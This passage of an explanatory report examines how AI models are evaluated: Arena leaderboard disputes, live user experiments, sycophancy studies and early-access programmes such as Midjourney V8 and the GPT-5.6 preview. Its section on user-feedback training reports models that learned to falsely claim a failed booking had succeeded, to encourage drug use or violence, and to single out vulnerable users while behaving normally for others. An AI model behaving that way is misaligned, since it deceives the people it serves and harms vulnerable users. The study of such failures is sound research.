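The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge didn't improve. Arena objected that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge differs from its live vote. The objection is fair, although rankings from this test closely match Arena's own. The experiment shows that training this way could improve a model's ranking, but it doesn't prove that any company did so. *From Lists to Emojis* similarly warns that models can climb the leaderboard by exploiting a preference for lists, bold text, links and emojis.

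### Llama 4 Maverick and the new rules

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, but visitors to Arena had voted on a different, experimental version. The published score therefore did not apply to the model people downloaded, and more votes on the experimental version would not have corrected this. The experimental version was also one of the models that dropped when Arena's analysis of tone adjusted for cheerfulness and emojis, so some of its success was probably due to its tone.

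Arena changed several rules after these disputes. It insisted that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but promised to state explicitly that every developer could test multiple variants, and did so in LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, dated 27 May 2025. Arena also promised a public list of retired models, because Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in. Since September 2025, if a developer first tested a model anonymously, Arena has marked its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

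The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses the Maverick problem. A developer can publish a score up to two weeks before general release if it makes the model openly available on Arena and confirms in writing that the released model will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the released one.

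Arena did not adopt the two strictest proposals, which were to publish every private result and to limit how many variants each developer can test at a time (for example, to three). Its newest rules, described in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before voting is complete.

### How independent is Arena?

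Testing models before release is now a large part of what the site does. The rules guarantee that at least 20% of comparisons will be between two publicly available models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one. Developers also receive the conversations to help them improve the model. In return, visitors can try new models early for free.

Arena also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this business reached an annual rate of $100 million in June 2026, eight months after it began. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026) reports that investors put in another $200 million in October, at a valuation of $3.1 billion. In the announcement, Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in real use, and said it was taking on this role.

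Arena's customers have an interest in their own rankings, but that is not evidence that Arena favours them. Singh and colleagues wrote before the paid service existed, so their data can't show whether paying makes a difference. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the separate concern that models may become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site. This could happen even if Arena treated every company equally.

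Arena no longer relies on votes alone. Its *Product Changelog* lists a ranking for factual accuracy, added in July 2026, and an Alignment Index, added in October. The index measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished. Visitors who vote for the more pleasing of two answers may not notice any of these failures.

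Outsiders can check some of Arena's work because it publishes the software that calculates the scores. In May 2025 it promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce the rankings. But in its newest rules, Arena mentions only "a fraction of the data".

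## What does a live experiment on real users show?

Unlike a vote on Arena, a live experiment mostly records what people do while they use a product for their own purposes.

### Random groups and measures

*Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (Zhang, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a 54-day test of a Google product that designs app screens from a written request. The new version added a planning step to try to stop repeated requests from producing nearly identical designs. Software used each user's ID to assign them to one of 1,000 effectively random buckets. For the first four days, 1% of users got the new version and another 1% served as the control group. Each group then grew to 10% of users. Because the ID doesn't change, people stayed in the same group on every visit.

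If users could choose the new version, enthusiasts would probably try it first, and they might use any version more than other people do. Random assignment spreads enthusiasts evenly between the versions, so a later difference between large groups comes from either the new version or chance.

Both groups also have to run at the same time. Google upgraded the underlying model for everyone midway through its test. In the control group, server errors fell from 1.303% to 0.328%, and the share of tasks finished within a minute rose from 47% to 53%. A developer who compared one month with the next could easily have attributed those gains to the planning step.

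Before the test starts, the developer should choose one main measure and several guard measures, which must not get worse. *SAGE* (2026) describes tests of different instructions for Ash, a mental health support chatbot. The main measure is the share of users who return the next day. A version that does worse on separate tests of safety or sycophancy (the tendency to please users at the expense of truth or their interests) can't win, no matter how many users return.

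Choosing the main measure after the experiment makes it easy to mistake luck for success. The Google team reported 17 measures. If they were independent and the two versions were equally good, at least one would still show a "significant" difference 58% of the time. Over the full test, three measures showed significant differences, all unfavourable to the new version. Fewer tasks finished within 100 seconds, server errors rose and the number of daily users fell by 1.3%. The first two are easy to believe, because the new version does more work. The third is harder to interpret, and the researchers say they would need records of individual users to explain it.

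### What do clicks and visits mean?

Every common measure has an obvious interpretation, but also some less flattering ones.

| What the developer records | Obvious meaning | What else it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | The answer was good | The user enjoyed being flattered, or was being polite at the end of a chat |
| Thumbs down | The answer was bad | It was correct but unwelcome, or arrived too slowly |
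| Choice between two answers | One was better | One looked better at a glance, and the user wanted to move on |
| Retry | The answer was unsatisfactory | The user was curious to see another version |
| Copied or exported output | It was useful | The user planned to repair it elsewhere |
| Long session | The user was enjoying it | The model needed several attempts to get it right |
| Return visit | The product was useful | Habit, dependence or an unfinished task |

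Users also rarely give a thumbs up or thumbs down. Google's users gave 6,112 ratings in 3.39 million tasks, or about one for every 555 tasks, and the people who rate may not be typical.

Nie and colleagues found several biases in the thumbs-up data from Meta's character chatbots. Users often rewarded the final answer but not a clarifying question, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups would learn to write a long answer instead of asking what the user meant. Users also tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The ratio of positive to negative ratings depended on the activity, such as romantic role-play or making images, so a rise in approval may only mean that people are doing more of the things they usually rate highly. Meta decided not to train its models directly on predicted thumbs-ups and used them only to help choose training examples.

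### How many users, and for how long?

Suppose 2.0% of users press thumbs-down at least once during a test, and the developer wants to know if the new model raises this to 2.2%. A common rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the share of users who press the button, taken halfway between the two values, and *d* is the difference to detect. The calculation is 16 × 0.021 × 0.979 / 0.002², or about 82,000 users in each group.

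The 16 comes from the 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for rater panels, which add up to 2.8. Both groups contribute random error, which doubles the variance, and 2 × 2.8² is 15.7, which rounds to 16.

If each group gets 10% of users, the product needs about 820,000 active users during the test. Detecting a rise to only 2.1% would require about 321,000 users in each group, or 3.2 million active users in total. Small products have too few users for such tests, and tests on large products can still miss rare faults.

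The rule counts users rather than clicks, because one annoyed person may press thumbs-down many times. In the Google test, the control group gave 430 thumbs-downs and the group with the new version gave 366, on almost the same number of screens. If each press were independent, this difference would be just large enough to be statistically significant. But Google calculated its margins of error from the buckets of users, which made them about one and a half times as wide. Thumbs-downs per screen fell by 14.6%, with a margin of error from a 32.8% fall to a 3.5% rise. The new version may have annoyed people less, but the test couldn't show it. Reliably detecting a real fall of that size would have taken about three times as much data, or more than five months at the same rate.

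A test can also be too short, however many people take part. People may use a new model more at first because they are exploring it, then use it less, which is called a novelty effect. The opposite also happens, when people dislike a change at first because their usual prompts no longer work. An early look at nine days of data from the Google test suggested that users of the new version were asking for more corrections. Over the full 54 days, the correction rates were 38.05% with the new version and 37.91% without it, which is no clear difference. The early rise may have happened because users were still adjusting, or by chance. A developer who stops a test as soon as a difference looks significant will often be acting on chance. Fixing the length in advance helps, as does looking separately at people who joined during the test, because they never used the old version.

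Meta's seven-day tests of its character chatbots therefore say little about what happens after the first week.

Even a long test with many users can mislead if the developer looks only at the average. Suppose a new model raises the return rate by 1 percentage point for 95% of users and lowers it by 10 points for the other 5%, perhaps because it has become worse in their language. The average still rises by 0.45 points. To see the drop, the developer would have to check that language separately, with enough users in the smaller group for a reliable result.

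An average can also mislead if it leaves out people who stopped using the product. Meta's "engagement depth" is the average amount of activity among people who used the characters at all. If 50 light users send two messages each and 50 heavy users send 20, the average is 11. If a new model then drives away half of the light users, the average rises to 14, although nobody is sending more messages. Meta also reports "engagement breadth", which measures how regularly everyone in the group used the characters, so it would fall when those users left. For V11, one of Meta's most successful versions, depth rose by 18.2% and breadth by 4.47%, so a loss of light users can't explain the gain in depth.

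### What have live experiments found?

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most detailed early accounts of a live experiment. It describes tests on Chai Research's app, where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The chatbot wrote several replies to each message, a second model scored them, and the user saw the one with the highest score. The researchers trained three versions of the second model. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, one predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing retry, and one predicted both. New users got one of the three versions, or a chatbot with no second model, for 30 days.

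| What the second model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30% gain could mean that 13 users in 100 remained instead of 10. The version with the longest conversations did worst of the three at keeping users. With margins of about 4.5 points on each retention figure, the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real. Chai usually measured conversation length over 12 hours first, and ran the slower 30-day test only on versions that beat the previous record. That screening could have eliminated the second version, which barely lengthened conversations but kept many more people. The advantage of all three versions also grew over the month, so a one-week test would have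 understated it.

The paper is rough, with some results still marked "X", so its numbers warrant a little caution. But the finding about length is plausible, since a person can talk to a chatbot for a whole evening and not want to do it again.

Live tests also show when an automatic judge is wrong. Before Meta released V12 of its character model, an automatic judge preferred V12's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users. In the live test, engagement breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the model too heavily on the judge's preferences, which no longer reflected what people wanted. On conversations from Meta's own testers, the judge had preferred V12 only 43.7% of the time, and the company now treats such a disagreement between the two sets of conversations as a warning. It also tries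 to keep the judge's win rate for a new version below 65%. V12 used far more emojis than most other versions, which may have contributed to both results.

Judges can also go out of date quickly. A judge that Meta trained on people's choices up to September 2024 correctly predicted about 50% to 51% of the choices collected from live chats over the next three months, no better than chance. Adding newer choices to the training data improved its accuracy on the later batches.

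AI models may be wrong about what people respond to. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. When they asked AI models to write answers that would get more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. On the real sites, popular answers stood out more for emotion and memorable expression, and explicit reasoning was weakly associated with lower popularity. This is only indirect evidence about live tests, because nobody assigned the answers at random and an answer's votes depend partly on when it appeared and who saw it. It also doesn't show that people are better off with less reasoning. It is still a reason not to replace a test on people with an AI model's guess about engagement.

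The strongest argument for live experiments is that they test the whole product on users' real requests. A rater who compares two finished answers doesn't notice that one took longer to arrive. When Chai deliberately delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. In the Google test, the extra planning step caused more server errors, which raters looking at finished designs would not see. Users also have a stake in the result. Someone who needs a screen design for work tomorrow will notice if it is unusable, and may ask for corrections or leave without exporting it.

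### Users can like a model that harms them

People's choices are good evidence of what they want, but what they want may not help them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this with advice about personal conflicts. In one of their three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot took the person's side in only half of the conversations.

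Participants whose chatbot agreed with them rated its answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. But they were also 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on judgement were larger in two experiments with 1,605 people who imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

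The flattering chatbot would probably win a live test that mainly measured return visits. Thumbs and star ratings would also favor it, and the damage would be to a relationship that the developer can't observe. This problem also occurs outside the laboratory. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the model was too sycophantic.

The experiment doesn't show exactly how much people like flattery, because it had no neutral chatbot. According to an earlier preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people disliking a chatbot that condemned them. The real conflicts were also chosen to be ambiguous, so some participants may have been right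 not to apologise. The researchers measured what people intended to do, but didn't check whether they did it. There is strong evidence that people prefer agreement, but weaker evidence of lasting harm.

Training on users' approval could make the problem worse. In the 2024 paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a flight, but the booking system returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the system, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

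Most worryingly, even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and gave everyone else normal advice. Averaging over users would not reveal this, because 98% would see nothing wrong and the rest would be pleased. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also often missed it. But another AI model played the users, and the researchers wrote their profiles so that vulnerable people were recognisable. The study therefore shows that this kind of training can teach a model to target vulnerable people, but not how often this happens in real products.

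*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive, "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with the chatbot, 42% more than the 4.35 minutes spent by people using text. A product team that measured only time would have preferred the engaging voice.

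People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end of the study, saw other people less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores on each measure. That doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, because participants chose how long to chat. Someone having a difficult month might feel lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more.

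At the same amount of use, people with the engaging voice were slightly less dependent than those who typed, so the trial doesn't support the view that a more engaging design is always more harmful. But the voice also made people spend more time with the chatbot, and this comparison leaves out any harm from the extra time. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the trial couldn't show whether people would have been better off without one.

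A developer can't settle these questions with a one-week test of return visits. It could ask a random sample of users a month later whether the advice had worked out, and compare the answers between the groups. But those answers would still rely on users' own judgement, which flattery distorted in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. For advice about health or relationships, the developer also needs guard measures that don't depend on users being pleased, such as expert reviews of conversations.

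### Is it fair to test on people who don't know?

Academic researchers normally need people's consent before experimenting on them. Stanford's ethics board approved the study by Cheng and colleagues, and participants gave informed consent. To limit distress, the researchers chose conflicts with fairly low stakes. Afterwards they told participants whether their chatbot had been set to agree or disagree, and explained that its responses weren't a real judgement of their behaviour. An ethics board also approved the OpenAI and MIT trial.

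Companies often do much less. When Chai and Meta explain how they assigned users to groups, neither describes asking for permission or telling users afterwards. Yet the conversations can be very personal. Meta showed some users' conversations to paid annotators, after filtering them for identifying details. Chai published 50 million partial conversations, which it described as anonymised, so that others could build engaging chatbots.

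Developers can reasonably defend running experiments without telling users the details or asking permission each time. Without an experiment, they would probably give the new model to everyone at once, which would expose more people to any fault and make the fault harder to detect. Telling people exactly what is being tested could also change how they behave. Asking permission for every small change would exhaust them, and few would object to a minor test, such as whether a faster server makes them happier.

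This defence is much weaker when the test could affect someone's health or relationships. A person who turns to a chatbot in distress hasn't agreed to take part in a test of whether different instructions bring more people back the next day. According to *SAGE*, clinicians review the instructions for Ash before the live tests, which offers some protection. *SAGE* also defends using return visits as the main measure, partly because the company can't study long-term benefits until enough people keep using the chatbot. That is a sensible reason to measure return visits, but it doesn't resolve the lack of consent.

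Developers could tell users that they run experiments and let them opt out, without revealing which version anyone has. If the software removes people who opt out before it forms the groups, the comparison remains fair, although the result may not apply to them. For a companion or mental health product, asking people to opt in would be better. The developer would have fewer participants and wait longer for results, but it could explain the risks beforehand and contact participants afterwards if the new version proved harmful.

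## What do early-access testers find before release?

People with early access know they are testing an unfinished model, unlike most participants in a live experiment. They use it for days or months on their own work, so they can tell the developer what they were trying to do when it failed. However, the developer picks them or they volunteer, and many have reasons to speak well of the model.

### Who gets early access, and on what terms?

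Partner firms try the model in their own products or daily business before release. Individual reviewers usually have an audience or a useful speciality. Axios reported that one reviewer, Pietro Schirano of the start-up MagicPath AI, wrote in July 2026 that he had been testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 "for months". In an artists' programme, the developer lets artists use the model in their work, as OpenAI did in 2024 with its video model Sora.

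An opt-in alpha lets any subscriber try an unfinished version. Midjourney tests its image models this way, and OpenAI promised in 2025 to add an alpha phase. Safety testers instead try to find out whether anyone could make the model do something dangerous. Some may soon start much earlier, since OpenAI plans to let outside groups assess its models during training, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*.

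| Kind of tester | What they get | What they owe | What reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner firms | Time to adapt their products before launch | Whatever the contract requires, usually including secrecy | Failures on real workloads, blocked requests |
| Individual reviewers | A head start, and news for their followers | Often silence until an agreed date | Private comments, then public verdicts |
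| Artists | Free use, sometimes grants or publicity | Secrecy, and sometimes approval before they share work | Requests for features, records of what they made |
| Alpha subscribers | Early use, at their own expense | Nothing, though the developer asks for ratings | Ratings, forum posts, records of use |
| Safety testers | Access for attacks on the model, sometimes pay | Findings, and care with dangerous ones | Ways around the safeguards |

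Firms and reviewers rarely publish their terms, so those two rows describe common practice.

### How Midjourney tested V8

Midjourney announced nearly every step of its V8 test to subscribers. In the weeks before the alpha, it held several "rating parties", in which volunteers picked the more beautiful of two images. For the first round, it deliberately made images that were plain, boring or bad, so that its system could learn what people disliked. By the third round, Midjourney wanted to learn what people thought was good. For the final round, it showed images in very different styles and used the votes to adjust personalisation, which adapts pictures to each subscriber's taste.

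In every round, the company told voters that the images did not represent the coming model, so they were not judging V8 itself. The images also came from random prompts by other users, so voters couldn't tell whether V8 would suit their own projects.

Midjourney subscribers could first try V8 on 17 March 2026, when the alpha opened on a separate website. In the launch notice, *V8 Alpha*, Midjourney promised pictures about five times faster and better results with detailed instructions. It also admitted that it was still working on the default look, the style a picture has when the user doesn't ask for one. It advised people to write longer prompts and turn the style setting up to its maximum, and said the best way to help was to mark their own pictures as liked or disliked. Unlike the ratings from the rating parties, these came from the people who had written the prompts.

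Opinions differed widely. Users praised more realistic bodies and better lettering, but Geeky Gadgets also lists complaints about flat or overly literal pictures, blocky shapes, grainy surfaces, and subjects that looked older than requested. Some users asked for an unusual camera angle and got a centred one. Curious Refuge's *Midjourney v8*, a review from a site about AI film-making, judged that V8 did only style especially well and was possibly worse than V7 on most other tests. The Decoder's *Midjourney V8 rolls out with 5x faster generation* reports that V8 failed its test prompt, a horse riding an astronaut, and that Google's and OpenAI's image models did significantly better.

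A vote between two finished pictures could not have revealed some of the problems with Midjourney V8.0. According to *Midjourney V8 Prompting* (Crosley, 2026), V8.0 had no working image prompts or image weights. An image prompt is a picture that the user supplies for the model to work from, and the weight sets how strongly it influences the result. Without them, illustrators couldn't use the last picture in a series to help produce the next one. People who worked through Discord, a chat service, had to move to the alpha website. High-resolution pictures used up four times as much of a subscription as ordinary ones.

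But the testers didn't discover all of this. Midjourney already knew that the default look was unfinished, and it presumably knew that image prompts were missing. On 21 March, four days into the alpha, it announced in *Relax mode for V8 Alpha* a new training run whose goals included a better default look, more creativity and better image prompts. The testers' early reactions may have made these problems more urgent, but it can't have taken weeks of use to reveal them.

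V8.1 followed on 14 April.

| | V8.0 alpha | V8.1 alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Default look | Unfinished, and over-polished or flat according to users | Close to V7 |
| Image prompts and weights | Not working | Restored |
| High resolution | Optional, at four times the standard price | On by default, three times faster and cheaper than before |
| Standard resolution | Already faster than V7 | Another 50% faster and 25% cheaper |
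| Style references and moodboards, which copy the look of chosen images | Two competing versions | "Super stable", according to Midjourney |

According to *v8.1... 😍😍* (2026), a set of release notes for the user community, V8.1 made better-looking images than V8.0 but followed prompts slightly less closely. This plausibly resulted from answering complaints about literal pictures, but it was a drawback for users who had liked V8.0 because it was literal. Midjourney kept V8.0 running alongside V8.1 for a while, so these users could compare the two on the same prompt.

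The ratings had a gap too. V8 could produce images at 2K resolution, about 2,000 pixels on each side, without enlarging a smaller picture. But in *High-res rating*, Midjourney admitted that it had never held a rating party at that size, and asked for votes to make large pictures more beautiful. The fault was in how Midjourney had used ratings, since a panel can easily judge large pictures.

Midjourney brought V8.1 to Discord and its main website on 30 April. In *V8.1 Updates*, it reported sharper images and said it was using new ratings to improve V8.2. On 10 June, 12 weeks after the alpha began, Midjourney made V8.1 the default "after your testing and feedback". Users who needed omni-reference, which puts a particular character or object into new pictures, still had to use V7.

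### What does a real project reveal?

Omni-reference matters to people who make a series of pictures. A storyboard artist who needs the same detective in 30 pictures has to redo the twelfth or start again if the detective's nose changes, even though each picture looks fine alone. A rater choosing the better of two pictures could miss this problem. Crosley still recommended V7 for storyboards and brand mascots in August, after V8.2 had become the default. A tester with a storyboard to finish might notice the inconsistency within an afternoon, so the kind of work testers do can matter more than how many weeks they have.

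Time matters more when people have to learn how to use the model. Midjourney warned that V8 might need entirely new ways of prompting, so some early complaints may have come from people writing prompts as they had for V7. Crosley recommends rating at least 200 images before judging V8, because personalisation starts to work after 40 ratings and becomes stable at around 200. A reviewer who spends an hour with the model will therefore miss some of what it can do. The reviewer's impressions are still informative, because many new customers will also begin without a profile and see the default look.

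Testers also find uses that the developer may not have planned. Midjourney's Style Creator builds a reusable style from pictures the user selects. Crosley advises starting it with a prompt that contains only a full stop, because a more detailed prompt ties the style to its subject. A rater with a fixed list of prompts has no reason to try this. A good tool can also change what people choose to do. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot company T3 Chat, wrote that GPT-5.6 was so good at operating a computer that it "made me use it 100x more". That is surely an exaggeration, but even a threefold increase would lead him to give the model tasks he had not given it before.

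### What can 300 testers miss?

Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of users, and *n* testers try the model. The probability that none of them encounters the fault is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of users would encounter a fault, the chance that 300 testers all miss it is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So when 300 testers report nothing, the developer can be about 95% confident that the fault affects no more than 1% of users. For *n* testers, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

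| Testers, none of whom met the fault | Share of users it may still affect |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The true share of users affected may be zero. But in a product with ten million users, a fault that affects 1% of them would reach 100,000 people, and a private programme with 300 testers could miss it.

The rule also assumes that the testers resemble the later users and report every fault they encounter. If only one in ten would report this fault, having no reports from 300 testers is about as informative as having none from 30 who would all report it, and the limit rises to around 10%. If the fault occurs only in Welsh and nobody in the programme writes Welsh, even 30,000 testers will not find it.

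Longer use helps testers find faults that occur at random. If 300 testers each do 200 tasks, they complete 60,000 in total, and a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks should appear about 60 times. Longer use helps much less with faults that depend on who the user is, because the same 300 people have the same languages, software and habits every day.

### Why did OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6?

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6, in three sizes called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that a small group of trusted partners would get the models through Codex, its coding tool, and its API, the interface that lets other software use a model. The Trump administration had approved about 20 customers, and OpenAI named none of them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity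 review* (2026). In *GPT 5.6 release*, the newsletter writer ndurner lists Ethan Mollick, Derya Unutmaz and Peter Gostev as having preview access. It isn't clear whether they count towards the 20.

The group was so small mainly because of a request from the US government. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' source said the government acted because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). In public, OpenAI put it more mildly,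 saying it had told the government about its partners' participation.

OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). But earlier that month, Anthropic had taken two models offline to comply with a government directive, so OpenAI may not have felt entirely free to refuse. The Information reported that Altman told staff a limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

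OpenAI also had its own safety concerns. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks, and that the model didn't cross the most serious risk threshold in OpenAI's rules. It added that such thresholds can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It cited this uncertainty and the size of the improvement as its reasons for strengthening safeguards and releasing the model in stages. Outside experts kept looking for ways around the safeguards during the preview.

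Product feedback was a benefit of the preview but probably not the reason for it. The safeguards could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation, and OpenAI expected that they would sometimes block or delay legitimate work. For example, a security engineer testing their own company's server can at first look much like an attacker. The preview could show how often legitimate work was blocked or delayed, which raters can't judge from finished answers because a blocked request doesn't produce one.

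The preview was a weak test of how ordinary customers would fare. It lasted 13 days and ended when OpenAI released the models to everyone on 9 July, as Notebookcheck notes. By the rule of three, a problem that affects one customer in seven could have gone unseen by all of the roughly 20 customers in the preview. Some of them may have had thousands of employees using the model, which would help to reveal random faults, but 20 organisations cover few industries and ways of working.

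OpenAI objected to this kind of access, arguing that a government process like this keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, foreign partners and people who defend computer systems. Altman wrote in a memo that it was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI had a commercial interest in a wider release, but the restriction did disadvantage those left out, because for 13 days the chosen customers could build on a model that their competitors couldn't try.

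The restriction also made claims about the model hard to check. People on the social network X were promoting and debating GPT-5.6 Sol before most of them could use it. The day before the public release, Axios warned that independent reviews were scarce and that many of the most enthusiastic comments came from OpenAI staff.

### Are early testers free to criticise?

Browne joked that he had started to "go insane" after losing access to GPT-5.6. Reviewers who depend on early access may well hesitate to criticise a company that can exclude them next time. Schirano, who called GPT-5.6 the best model he had ever used, runs an AI company, so he probably knows the models well but also stands to gain from excitement about AI, though this doesn't make his praise dishonest. Early-access testers can still be critical, and one of them, the investor Matt Shumer, said publicly that he preferred Anthropic's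 Fable.

Even if every published opinion is honest, the collection can mislead. Suppose 15 of 20 testers like a model and five don't. If all 15 publish their views but only one of the five does, 94% of the published verdicts are favourable, even though only 75% of the testers liked the model. The developer can avoid this mistake by asking all 20 privately, but the public can't.

Enthusiasts may also have a better experience than other people. Midjourney's alpha appealed to subscribers willing to visit a separate website and use an unfinished model. Many had probably already trained a personalisation profile, which carried over from V7 and which Midjourney recommended for good results. A newcomer without one would have seen more of the unfinished default look.

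The clearest public conflict over testers' terms concerned Sora, OpenAI's video model. On 26 November 2024, a group of its testers opened the unreleased model to the public through Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. In an open letter titled *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues objected that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion, while a few would have their films screened after a competition. They also complained that OpenAI had to approve every video before an artist could share it. They concluded that the programme was less about creative work than about advertising Sora as a useful tool for artists, which they called "art washing". They stressed that they weren't against using AI in art.

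OpenAI shut off early access to Sora for all the artists after three hours. By then, the public had made 217 videos, according to *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024). Elwes, who helped organise the protest, wrote that the group had knowingly given up its access to Sora and to any future OpenAI programme. Most testers with a complaint would probably not give up their access to make it public.

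OpenAI rejected the accusations. In a statement reported in The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), it said that participation was voluntary and that artists didn't have to give feedback or use the tool. Their only obligations were to use Sora responsibly and not to share confidential details during development. The company said hundreds of artists had helped it prioritise new features and safeguards, and promised further support through grants and events.

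The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether free access was a fair exchange for the artists' help. Paying them would not have been expensive. At the roughly $90 an hour that designers earned in TASTE, 15 hours of work from each of around 300 artists would have cost about $405,000. OpenAI could reply that it hadn't asked anyone for 15 hours, and that unlimited use of an expensive video model was worth something.

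The approval rule is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to judge the model. A company has good reasons to check what people reveal about an unreleased product, but if it can stop an artist from sharing a video in which a face melts, outsiders will see mostly the successes. The rule distorts the developer's view less, because OpenAI would still learn about the melting face.

It is hard to tell how many of the testers agreed with the protest. Fewer than 20 named artists and groups signed the original letter, alongside some anonymous testers. By the next day, more than 600 artists had signed, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024). That is about twice the number in the programme, because the organisers invited anyone who agreed with the letter to sign it.

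A developer that wants frank criticism could guarantee testers access for a fixed period, whatever they say, and let them publish failures as well as successes once the model is public. It could also invite some regular users of a competing model, who have less reason to be loyal.

### Which version did they test, and how many agreed?

A tester's report may describe a model that no longer exists. People who tried Midjourney V8.0 in March and then left never saw the version that became the default in June. Midjourney had warned them that everything they were using was "Alpha and temporary". The version number isn't always enough to identify what someone tested. During the alpha, Midjourney changed the default method for style references without renaming the model, and it later sharpened V8.1's images under the same number. A useful report therefore includes the date and settings, and preferably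 the prompt, so that the developer can repeat the task on the release candidate. Tasks that testers praised need repeating too, because a change that fixes one tester's complaint can remove what another tester liked.

It is also hard to tell from testers' reports how common a problem is. In August 2026, Midjourney tested a redesign of its website. Its *Changelog* (2026) reported that thousands of people had tried the new site in two weeks and hundreds had given thoughtful feedback. Suppose 300 of 3,000 testers write in, and 40 of them dislike the same thing. That is 13% of those who wrote, but only 1.3% of all testers. The true share who dislike it could be anywhere from 1.3% to over 90%, because the other 2,700 may be content, busy or no longer using the site.

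More discussion doesn't always produce agreement. When Midjourney offered two methods for style references during the V8 alpha, its guides and moderators were split over which was better. The company made the newer one the default. It was four times faster and cheaper, though less accurate, and David Holz, Midjourney's founder, found it more "fun". Midjourney also planned a session in which the whole community would rank what to improve next. Everyone there would consider the same options, but people who had already given up on V8 probably wouldn't attend. To hear from them, a developer could send the same few questions to a random sample of everyone who had opened the alpha.

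## Why can a model win people's votes and still break their work?

Suppose a travel agent uses a model to write itineraries, and an itinerary is usable only if every train in it runs. The old model gets every train right in 40 out of 100 itineraries. The new model does so in only 30, but it writes more charmingly, and raters who don't check the timetables prefer it 65 times out of 100. Their votes reflect what they liked, but the agent now has a quarter fewer usable itineraries to sell.

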